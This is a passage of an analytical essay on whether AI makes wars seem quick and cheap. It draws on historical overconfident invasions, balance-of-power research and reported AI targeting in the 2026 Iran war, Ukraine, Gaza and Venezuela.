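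An article in War on the Rocks objects that such games offer little insight into nuclear conflict between humans, who still control the weapons. The instructions given to the AI players may also affect escalation as much as the choice of model does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, in which the AI players took opportunities to de-escalate until the game's objective changed. Payne's games always ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the players to treat any concession as a defeat.

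This criticism weakens the claim that language models are aggressive by nature, but it doesn't make them safe advisers, because it suggests that their answers depend largely on the question. If A's staff asks a model how to take the island in nine days, it may get a detailed plan, even though the same model might recommend a lease if asked how A could settle the dispute with the least loss.

### How a government could correct its forecast

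Governments misjudged wars long before they had software, so AI advice should be compared with the judgment of unaided ministers and generals. Renic sets out the case for AI before explaining why he doubts it. A program could gather more evidence than a human staff, compare more courses of action and be unaffected by the group pressure that silences doubters. It also has no desire for revenge. On this view, A's cabinet would learn from a good system that the landing would take five months, and there would be no war.

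There is some evidence that AI helps planners. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 war game at the US Army Command and General Staff College in which AI let novice planners do more work and apply military doctrine more thoroughly. But the account comes from supporters of wider AI use, and planners who apply doctrine well can still misjudge who will win.

A government can test a forecasting program on smaller questions, such as how many drones will survive jamming in an exercise, how long a damaged runway will take to repair or whether a convoy will arrive on time. If the program gives ten independent operations an 80 per cent chance each of succeeding and five or fewer succeed, its forecasts are probably too optimistic, because an accurate program would do that badly only about 3 per cent of the time. Such tests would expose excessive optimism about equipment and logistics. They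 would reveal much less about whether B's government would surrender, since no exercise can reproduce that decision.

Renic's strongest objection is that a forecast can be right about the fighting but leave out what happens afterward. He argues that software would have correctly confirmed that NATO was certain to win militarily in Libya in 2011, but the country then collapsed politically. A's nine-day forecast could likewise be accurate about the landing but omit the years in which A would have to govern a hostile island within range of B's missiles.

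Training helps reduce over-trust in automated systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and concluded that organisations can reduce this bias through training, design and better procedures. The West Point results are consistent with this. But ministers may not get the courses and tests that cadets do, and may see a war forecast for the first time during a crisis.

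Armed forces can also appoint a red team, an independent group that looks for faults in a plan or acts as the enemy. Its independence matters because leaders who pick the most hopeful of several estimates will tend to overstate their chance of winning. Suppose five groups each estimate A's chance of winning, without bias but with errors that typically run to about 10 points in either direction. If the cabinet adopts the highest estimate, it will be about 12 points too high on average. A red team gives the cabinet a reason to consider the lowest estimate too.

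AI might make red teams cheaper and more common. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI system that played the opposing state in a war game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. According to Wolfe, there has been much less interest so far in AI that can act as a realistic opponent than in AI that helps commanders decide. Such a program could play B's side in hundreds of simulated landings and look for ways to sink the fleet. But if it used the same data and underlying model as A's planners, it might miss the same weaknesses they did, and its failure to stop the landing would make the cabinet more confident without good reason.

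Leaders can still ignore a red team or read only the summary of its report. Before any crisis, A's parliament could make this harder by passing a law that requires the cabinet to hear the red team in person and to postpone an attack if the team's estimate is far below the generals'.

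## Earlier wars that were expected to be quick and cheap

Governments were forecasting quick victories long before they had software to help them. O'Hanlon argues that such forecasts often come before wars, and four of his cases can be checked more closely: Germany in 1914 and 1941, the United States in 2003 and Russia in 2022. In all four, the attacker took pride in its armed forces, but it is harder to establish whether that pride led it to attack.

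### Germany in 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. In December 1905 the chief of its General Staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, left his successor a memorandum on how to do it. German armies would bypass the French fortresses by going through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilising, and then turn east against Russia. Oliver Stein writes in *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that the planners set a destination for every day of the advance.

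Germany's real advantage was time, because Russia was slow to mobilise. O'Hanlon traces German overconfidence to the country's excellent railways and arms industry, but France and Russia had railways and modern artillery too. Germany's advantage was shrinking because Russia could mobilise faster from about 1910, and the German staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much hope of winning. In December 1912 Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, told a meeting of military leaders that war should come "the sooner the better". Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) quotes the diary of an admiral at the meeting, who complained that Moltke did not go on to propose an ultimatum that would start the war.

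Historians dispute whether the planners expected a short war. In the 1970s and 1980s, Lancelot Farrar, Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder argued that a "short-war illusion" and faith in attack helped cause the war. Stig Förster, Holger Herwig and Annika Mombauer have since argued that Germany's military leaders knew a long war was possible or even likely. In *Imagined War* (1914-1918-online, 2025), David Morgan-Owen reviews the debate and finds no consensus among the leaders of any country that the war would be short. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, Lieber goes further, arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, "with eyes wide open" about its likely length and bloodshed, and had no bold plan for a quick victory.

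Moltke's decisions support the newer view. He left the Netherlands out of the invasion so that Germany could import goods through a neutral neighbour during a blockade. He also tried to stockpile supplies for a long war, but the war ministry stopped him. Officials there assumed that modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up. Stein finds that many of Schlieffen's students also expected a short war, so Lieber probably overstates how far German officers agreed.

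Morgan-Owen explains German strategy largely as a gamble on a fast offensive by generals who dreaded a long war. If this is right, Moltke expected terrible losses and still preferred war soon to war later. Civilian politicians made the final decision, and few of them seem to have expected a quick victory either. The case therefore gives much less support than O'Hanlon suggests to the idea that leaders are more willing to fight when they expect an easy war. It fits better with fear of a growing rival. According to a review on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg found similar fears among Russian and French leaders.

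The hope of a quick victory lasted six weeks, until the Battle of the Marne. Four years of fighting followed, and Germany lost.

### Germany against the Soviet Union in 1941

German leaders' expectations in 1941 are in far less doubt. In December 1940 Adolf Hitler ordered his forces to prepare to crush the Soviet Union in a quick campaign, and army planners thought a few months would be enough. About three million German soldiers attacked on 22 June 1941. On 3 July Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had probably won the campaign within two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

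O'Hanlon attributes the mistake to pride in German technology and fighting skill after the defeat of France in 1940, and notes that the troops went deep into Russia without winter coats. Yet Germany had no overall lead in equipment. The Soviet Union had several times as many tanks, its new T-34 was better than most German models, and the German army still relied on more than half a million horses. German commanders did have better radios, more experience and a proven way of combining tanks with aircraft. They also despised their opponent, partly because the Red Army had fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and partly because they had learned from Nazi ideology to regard Slavs as inferior.

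Hitler also attacked because he wanted land, grain and oil, wanted to destroy communism, and hoped that Britain would make peace once it had lost its last potential ally on the continent. O'Hanlon himself describes him as a leader willing to fight long and hard. Hitler might therefore have attacked even if he had expected a harder war, though perhaps later and with better preparation. The Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow in December 1941. The war lasted until May 1945, killed about 27 million Soviet people and ended with Soviet troops in Berlin.

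German leaders took their victory over France as evidence of how they would fare against a different army in a much larger country. State A's cabinet could make the same error if the state had just used drones to win a small war.

### The United States in Iraq in 2003

Technology influenced expectations most before the American invasion of Iraq. According to O'Hanlon, the administration of George W. Bush hoped that the "shock and awe" of precision weapons would make the war a "cakewalk". In February 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said he doubted that the war would last six months. He kept the invasion force small, although the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers.

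Rumsfeld's confidence in the weapons was largely justified. The invasion began on 20 March, American troops took Baghdad on 9 April, and about 140 Americans had died by the start of May. But the occupation lasted until December 2011. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died. Precision bombs did little to reduce the losses after Baghdad fell.

Fear also drove the decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush and his advisers said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and might pass them to terrorists. Iraq turned out to have no such stockpiles. Confidence in a short war probably made it easier to act on this fear, because winning support in Congress would have been much harder if the administration had expected eight years of fighting. The case fits premises 1 to 4 quite well, but premise 5 does not apply because Iraq was a weak state without nuclear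 weapons.

### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

Ukrainian forces captured copies of Russia's invasion orders, so the evidence about Russia's plans is unusually direct. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that Russia planned to invade over ten days and annex the country by August. One tank army was scheduled to be hunting down scattered remnants of the Ukrainian forces by the tenth day. Two of the report's four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and all four describe it as testimony rather than academic research.

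American intelligence chiefs gave a similar account two weeks into the invasion. The Los Angeles Times' *House Intelligence Committee hears details of worldwide threats* (2022) reports that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said President Putin had probably expected a war of days at most. William Burns, the CIA director, said Putin had been confident of a "quick, decisive victory at minimum cost". PBS's *CIA, NSA directors testify in House Intelligence hearing* adds that US officials believed he had counted on seizing Kyiv within two days. These expectations are almost exactly the belief in premise 3.

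Technology contributed to Russia's expectation of a short war in Ukraine in two ways. The Russian armed forces had been modernising for more than a decade, and their chief, General Valery Gerasimov, told British officers that Russia had reached parity with the United States in conventional forces. His assurances gave the security services confidence in the invasion plan. Russian officers had also written for years about "non-contact warfare", in which missiles and subversion paralyse a country before ground troops have to fight hard. Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, in RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion*, trace this idea partly to a misreading of the wars of the 1990s. The Russians thought that precision bombing had paralysed Iraq and Serbia, but those wars ended only after the West used large ground forces or threatened to. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal suggest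 that this mistake strengthened the expectation of a short war, but leave open how much it shaped the plan.

Most of Putin's errors concerned politics. According to Michigan Public (2022), Burns listed four false assumptions: that Ukraine was weak, Europe was distracted, Russia's economy could withstand sanctions, and its modernised army would fight well. Only the last was about Russia's own forces. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had surveyed Ukrainians and found them apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. The surveys may have been accurate, but people who dislike their government in peacetime can still fight an invader. Russian planners also assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops.

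Putin also had a motive for attacking soon. Burns later told CBS News that by the autumn of 2021 Putin had convinced himself that he was losing his chance to control Ukraine. That ambition had other causes, but his belief in an easy victory made early 2022 look like a good time to act on it.

Deception gave Russia twelve times as many troops as Ukraine north of Kyiv, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have succeeded if it had been executed competently. They think its greatest weakness was the lack of any fallback. A tiny group had drawn it up in secret, apparently without an independent red team, and nobody seems to have asked what would happen if a main assumption was wrong. Russia retreated from Kyiv after five weeks, and the war went on for years.

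An AI advantage could produce the same combination of errors. Better targeting software would give A's generals good reason to be confident about ships and missiles, and the cabinet might then pay less attention to whether the islanders would resist or B's allies would help.

### Large advantages that led to no great-power war

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. It knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one, which gave it a reason to use its own before it lost the advantage. Some Americans proposed doing so. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic weapons capacity of any country that began to make such weapons and was not a firm ally. President Harry Truman never adopted the idea, and in September 1950 he said on the radio that Americans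 did not believe in preventive war.

Morality was part of the reason, since a surprise attack would have looked like Pearl Harbor with the roles reversed. But American leaders also had little reason to expect an easy victory. They had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 a military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The monopoly did not make Stalin particularly cautious. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, and the United States and Britain responded with an airlift.

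Critics of the low-cost argument can fairly cite this case, because the United States held an atomic monopoly for four years and stayed at peace with the Soviet Union. A defender can reply that premise 3 was false throughout. If so, an AI advantage would be more dangerous than the atomic monopoly only if it made leaders expect to suffer less themselves, for instance by letting them stop the rival's army as well as bomb its factories.

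After 1991 the United States had another large lead in precision weapons. Less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles it used in the Gulf War that year were guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Between 1995 and 2011 the United States also fought in Bosnia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, but it did not attack Russia or China.

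This record is consistent with the idea that states fight small wars more readily when they expect to lose little, though the collapse of the Soviet Union would have given the United States more freedom to intervene even with older bombs. The record contains no example of a precision advantage leading to a great-power war. One likely reason is that Russia and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Another possible reason is that the United States had few grievances that a war with either could have settled. Both conditions held throughout the period, so the record cannot show how much each one mattered.

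### Successful quick wars and the selection problem

Some attackers who hoped for a short war got one. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. Its soldiers had breech-loading rifles, which they could reload lying down and several times faster than the Austrians could reload their muzzle-loaders. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks. The ground campaign of the Gulf War took 100 hours. The Prussian and German victories show that a military edge can bring quick victory over a great power, but they are weak evidence about a war between nuclear powers today, because neither Austria nor France had nuclear weapons. A cabinet that knew only about 1914, 1941, 2003 and 2022 would underestimate how often attackers who hope for a short war get one.

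Studying only wars that went badly for the attacker creates what statisticians call a selection problem. Many of those attackers will have been overconfident, but the sample leaves out states that were just as confident and won, and states that had an advantage and never attacked. The invented numbers below illustrate why these omissions matter.

| | 100 states with a large technological lead | 100 states without one |
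|---|---|---|
| Attacked and won quickly | 6 | 1 |
| Attacked and faced a long war | 4 | 4 |
| Did not attack | 90 | 95 |

In the full table, a technological lead doubles the chance of an attack, from 5 to 10 per cent, and most attackers with a lead win quickly. The list of failed quick wars contains only the eight cases in the middle row. Half of those attackers had a lead and half did not, so a reader who saw only the list might conclude that attacks always fail and that a lead makes no difference. The same eight failures could also occur if a lead made attacks rarer. If 200 states with a lead had stayed at peace instead of 90, the chance of an attack by a state with a lead would be just under 5 per cent.

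Bargaining also biases the record of past wars. Weak states that expect to lose quickly often give in to threats, so many of the easiest victories are won without a war. Many of the defenders who do fight have good reason to think they can hold out. Attackers may therefore do worse in actual wars than they would have done against the states that gave in.

### Whether equals or unequals fight more often

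Large statistical studies that test rival theories about the balance of power avoid part of this problem because they include pairs of states that stayed at peace. Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War* that many realist theories predict peace when states are about equal, because no state can impose its will on the others. The essays in *Parity and War* develop the opposite theory, that peace holds when one dominant state supports the existing order.

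The data mostly link war with roughly equal power. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, studied all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and identified six conditions that make war more likely. In order of importance, they are a shared border, no alliance, no advanced economy, no democracy, no overwhelming superiority on one side, and the presence of a major power. War was therefore less likely when one side was far stronger, but four other conditions mattered more. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, studied disputes between great powers, accounting for geography, alliances and nuclear weapons, and found very strong evidence that rough equality of power encouraged war.

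These results are evidence against the simple claim that a large lead brings war. They also fit the theory of mutual optimism, since two evenly matched states can each believe they would win. A modest AI advantage might therefore be more dangerous than an overwhelming one, because the weaker side would still have reason to think it could win.

Other researchers doubt that equality itself causes the fighting. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, notes that new states tend to appear in regional clusters and develop in similar ways, and that differences in power between them change little over time. Neighbours that became independent together, for example, may be equally strong and also have unsettled borders, and the borders could be the cause of their wars. According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still disagree about whether equality or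 superiority is more likely to trigger armed disputes, and many overlook the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's power as it operates farther from home. For example, if two states with equal forces fight over an island next to one of them, the nearer state has the advantage.

A state that gains power can become more dangerous even if unequal pairs of states fight less. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that larger and more powerful states have both more ability and more reason to fight. As an invented example, suppose a 10 per cent rise in state A's power raises the risk of conflict by 5 per cent because A can act in more places, while the greater inequality between A and state B lowers it by 2 per cent. The overall risk rises by about 3 per cent. Hegre likewise finds that the risk of conflict rises when one country alone becomes more powerful.

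None of these studies measured AI. Researchers usually estimate national power with an index of population, steel production, energy use, military spending and numbers of soldiers. A new targeting program would hardly change that index, even if it doubled the number of ships that A could sink. The findings also concern actual power, whereas the low-cost argument depends on what leaders believe about their power.

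Powell's (1996) model could reconcile some of the conflicting results. In the model, the risk of war depends on the gap between what each state has and what it could expect to get by fighting. Suppose A and B each control half of a disputed territory, and A's chance of winning all of it in a war is 50 per cent. If AI raises that chance to 70 per cent, there is a gap of 20 points and A has a reason to demand more. If A had controlled 70 per cent of the territory from the start, the same advance would have made its chance of winning match its share. China claims Taiwan but does not govern it, so by Powell's reasoning a Chinese AI advantage would be more likely to lead to new demands there than an American one.

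## What AI has done for the attacker in the wars of the 2020s

Armed forces have used AI in several wars since 2022, which provides some evidence on whether it makes attacking easier. AI could speed up an attacker's operations, reduce its losses or help it get the political result it wants. Success in one does not guarantee the others. State A could hit a thousand targets on the island in a day and still lose ships to the launchers it missed, or take the island and then face years of blockade.

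### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, the same software that had let twenty people do the work of a huge targeting cell.

At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described how Maven works. The system draws on about 170 sources of information, uses image recognition to detect, classify and track objects, and includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. After the software helps find a possible target, staff nominate it and a senior commander decides whether to strike. Shanahan thought it fair to ask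 how much of this is AI and how much is ordinary merging of data. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* adds that such tools match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess the results of strikes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions. By 11 March, when he said this, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. That averages about 410 targets a day between the first day and 11 March, and about 290 a day after that. Cooper described the opening assault as nearly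 double the scale of "shock and awe" in Iraq in 2003, according to Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*.

AI very probably made the campaign faster, but nobody outside the US government can say by how much. Armed forces choose some targets before a war and find others during the fighting, and the moderator of the CFR panel noted that many observers expect AI to matter more for the second group. Planners could have prepared much of the first day's list in advance by older methods. But News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude also helped with the preparations, proposing hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranking them by importance. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that makes Maven, declined to comment on its performance in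 Iran.

### American losses and spending

By late October the Pentagon had counted 21 Americans dead and 865 wounded in the Iran war. *Iran war's cost to American taxpayers grows to an estimated $47.1 billion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that 18 of the dead died in Iranian strikes, in crashes of combat aircraft or while disposing of Iranian drones. About 140 Americans died in the first six weeks of the Iraq war in 2003.

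The comparison is biased in AI's favor, because the United States sent a ground army into Iraq but fought Iran mainly from the air and sea. NATO had no combat deaths in its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, long before Maven existed. The low death toll in Iran could have resulted entirely from choosing an air campaign against an enemy with a weak air force.

Better evidence that AI saved lives comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. According to The Washington Institute, he said AI had cut the time needed to send a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that slow may arrive after the danger has passed or the missile has hit. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) takes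 its headline from Conley's claim. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the service that uses the tool and includes no count of the aircraft saved. According to a Small Wars Journal headline on 21 May, 42 aircraft were lost in the operation.

The financial cost of the Iran war to the United States was much higher than the first estimates. The Pentagon put it at $25 billion in late April and $29 billion two weeks later, partly because officials had refined their estimate of repairs and replacements (Rosenberg, 2026, *Pentagon Estimate for Iran War Cost Rises to $29 Billion*). By 13 November the figure was $48.3 billion (The Times of Israel, *Iran war has cost US more than $48 billion, Pentagon official says*). That excludes harm to the world economy and damage to American bases in eight countries, where Iran hit hundreds of buildings and other structures. Daily Sabah's *US Iran war costs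 reach $48.3B, excluding damaged base repairs* reports outside estimates of another $5 billion to $15 billion for the base repairs.

Replacing munitions accounted for about $29 billion of the October total. The Korea Times notes that interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, were the advanced weapons most in demand, and that a single Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars. If an interceptor costs $4 million and a drone $40,000, a defender who fires one interceptor at each drone spends a hundred times as much as the attacker. Software that finds targets faster does little to reduce this expense unless it finds the drones before Iran launches them.

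Few Americans died, yet the war was unpopular. In October, most voters told pollsters they wanted Congress to prioritize ending it, and energy prices had become an election issue. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections. The experiments on drones and public opinion had measured how people react to the risk to soldiers, but in this war voters also had to pay more for fuel.

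### Whether the campaign succeeded

American leaders expected a short war of several weeks, though they allowed that it might take longer. On 5 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that America was "winning decisively, devastatingly and without mercy" (Vergun, 2026, *This Week in DOW*). Six days later Trump told the news site Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target".

They had some reason to be confident. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said on 10 March that since the war began, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. Iran may have been saving some weapons, but American and Israeli strikes had clearly destroyed many launchers. Cooper later said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region.

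A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not end the conflict. In early December Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still claiming attacks on tankers. Its top security official said that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Gulf oil and gas, would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The strait was not actually closed. *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, AVDD's roundup of news reports, cites estimates that the region's oil flows had nearly returned to pre-war levels in October before falling by about 20 per cent in early November. The American blockade was hurting Iran, whose currency had fallen to a record low. Nine months into a war that Trump had promised would last weeks, both governments could still harm each other.

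Whether the United States succeeded depends on what it wanted. The campaign largely met Cooper's aim of weakening Iran's forces, at least for a time. But HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* points out that the Trump administration also urged Iranian patriots to "seize this moment", which suggests it hoped for a new government. By that standard, the campaign had failed by December.

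John Arquilla, a veteran defence analyst, gave a harsher verdict while the bombing was still going on. His *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026) argued that even advances in AI could not make strategic bombing work, and he expanded on this in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Arquilla argues that strategic bombing, which means attacking an enemy's homeland to make its government give in, has rarely won a war by itself. American bombers flattened North Korean cities and dropped more on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, without winning either war. Air Force generals hoped that AI would change this, but in his view Iran, Gaza and Lebanon show that it does not.

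Arquilla's history is persuasive about bombing, but it doesn't show that AI is useless to an attacker. If bombing fails with or without AI, the Iran campaign is weak evidence about AI in a campaign with a better method. Arquilla expects AI to help greatly with drones that support troops and ships. State A's landing would be that kind of campaign, because A wants to occupy a place and doesn't need B's government to give in first.

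Iran's response explains part of the gap between the number of targets hit and the result. Shanahan told the CFR panel that Iran had decided at the start not to fight air force against air force or navy against navy, because it knew it would lose. Instead, apparently without any AI, it used thousands of cheap drones to attack bases, Gulf oil and gas plants and an Amazon data centre. Maven's ability to find Iranian ships and launchers did not make the Gulf's economy less vulnerable to these attacks.

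The United States also ran short of targets. In July Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His explanation fits the sequence of events, although he was describing the leaders' thinking as an outsider.

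### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The US government has not disclosed what part AI played, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

What is known comes mainly from officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Before the attack, Maven helped staff finish in minutes the checks that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and no one from the teams responsible for preventing civilian harm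 reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some officers expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

These accounts do not show that a program chose the school. RUSI attributes the strike to human error over faulty data, and GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warns against blaming AI without evidence. Speed may still have contributed. Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of attention, but this assumes that one team examined every target in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel could give each target nearly an hour. The real figure is secret, but a commander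 who doubles the number of strikes without adding reviewers halves the time for each check.

The mistake also had political consequences. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, but the White House dismissed the finding. If State A hit a school on the island, the nine-day forecast might still hold, but B's government would find it harder to accept any settlement.

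### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Ukraine has had much longer to adapt than Iran, and neither side in its war with Russia has kept a large technological lead for long. Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

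Most of the drones in these figures contained little or no AI. Feldstein told the CFR panel that drones and AI had overlapped very little until the last couple of years. He said that one Ukrainian operator may now control five or even ten drones at once, but that he knew of no true AI swarm anywhere. AI has been more important in sorting information. Ukraine's former deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month to find targets and map them, according to Arab News.

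Russia and Ukraine have each learned to copy or block the other's improvements. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine fielded its own the following year. On some other Ukrainian drones, the pilot picks the target and AI steers the drone through the last part of the attack after the link has failed.

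Innovations also spread from one war to another. Iran gave Russia parts and plans for its Shahed attack drones from about 2022. Russia has since improved their guidance with AI, and Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official on the CFR panel, described credible early reports that Russia is now supplying better versions to Iran. An attacker who relies on a new drone for surprise may therefore face a similar one a year later, because an opponent can get it from an ally without having to develop it.

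AI has sped up the attacker's operations but has not brought victory sooner. Arquilla writes that Russian troops in Ukraine have recently gained ground more slowly than the British did at the Somme in 1916. The British advanced about 10 kilometres in four and a half months, or roughly 70 metres a day. Drones detect troops gathering for an assault and hit them before they reach the front. Mines, artillery and a shortage of trained soldiers also slow the advance, so it would be wrong to attribute the stalemate to AI. But the war does not support the idea that better sensors and cheaper drones mainly help attackers. Russia planned a ten-day invasion and has lost far more soldiers than it expected.

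### Gaza and Venezuela

Israeli forces in Gaza used several AI systems to propose targets, including Gospel, which suggested buildings, and Lavender, which suggested people. With these systems, analysts' output rose from about 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 a day, according to Arab News. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, made that comparison when describing the short war of May 2021. The figures count proposed targets and don't measure how many were correct or worth attacking.

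The Israeli military disputes the most serious accusations. In 2024 it told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Others have reported that officers spent very little time on these checks. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the officers accepted the system's recommendations "pretty uncritically".

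AI gave Israel more targets in Gaza, but it did not make the war short. Hundreds of Israeli soldiers and tens of thousands of Palestinians died, and after two years Israel was still negotiating a ceasefire with Hamas, the group it had set out to destroy. Israel might have lost more soldiers without AI, but there is no way to know how the same war would have gone with older methods.

The American operation in Venezuela in January 2026 looks much more like an easy success. In a single night, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country without losing a soldier. The military used Claude in the operation, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. The reporting rests on unnamed sources and does not establish what the model did, so The Cove, an Australian Army website, goes too far in calling this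 the first confirmed use of a large language model in such a raid. The model could have helped to plan the raid or merely summarised documents. The raid is therefore evidence that a small, well-prepared operation can succeed quickly and with few losses to the attacker, but it is very weak evidence that AI was the reason.

### Whether AI influenced the decision to fight

The argument that AI makes war seem affordable applies only if confidence in AI makes leaders more willing to attack. No direct evidence has emerged that it did so in any of these wars. Israel's war in Gaza followed the Hamas attack of October 2023, and Putin's confidence in 2022 came mainly from his low opinion of Ukraine and from Russia's modernised army.

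Iran is the most likely case of AI influencing a decision to go to war. Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, and the attack began the next month. Maven was ranking targets while the military prepared for a possible war. But a list of targets helps to carry out an attack that a president is considering for other reasons, and nobody has published an AI forecast of a quick victory. An essay in Common Dreams raises the possibility that Trump's generals, his friends in Silicon Valley or Israel's prime minister persuaded him that American superiority would allow the United States to defeat Iran's military quickly.

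The raid in Venezuela may have done more than any program to encourage that belief, because it had succeeded only eight weeks earlier. In 1941, German leaders similarly inferred from their victory in France that they could defeat the Soviet Union. The raid's influence on Trump is also a guess. Cabinet discussions are secret, and if a briefing on AI did sway the decision, the evidence could take decades to appear. For now, these wars provide much better evidence on whether AI reduces the losses and expense of fighting than on whether it makes leaders choose to fight.

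### From weaker opponents to equals

Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not protect its own airspace, yet the United States, with a large lead in AI, could not turn 13,000 strikes into a settlement. It should expect even more trouble with China. Iran's simple drones reached bases in eight countries. A great power could also hit ports, satellites and data centres, including targets on the attacker's own territory.

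This reasoning has a weakness, because how long a defender holds out depends on what it has at stake as well as on its strength. Iran's government was fighting for its survival after losing its leader on the first day, whereas State B would be fighting for an island. A weak state fighting to survive may hold out longer than a strong state defending something it values less. The Iran war therefore shows more about how hard it is to force a government to surrender than about how hard it is to take a limited objective by surprise.

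Fast targeting would probably help an attacker less against an equal opponent. In the Iran war, Maven relied on satellites, data links and distant computers that Iran could rarely disrupt. Such an opponent could disrupt all three and would have its own software. Even Iran reportedly benefited from satellite images of American forces that a Shanghai company, MizarVision, had labelled with AI and posted online, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

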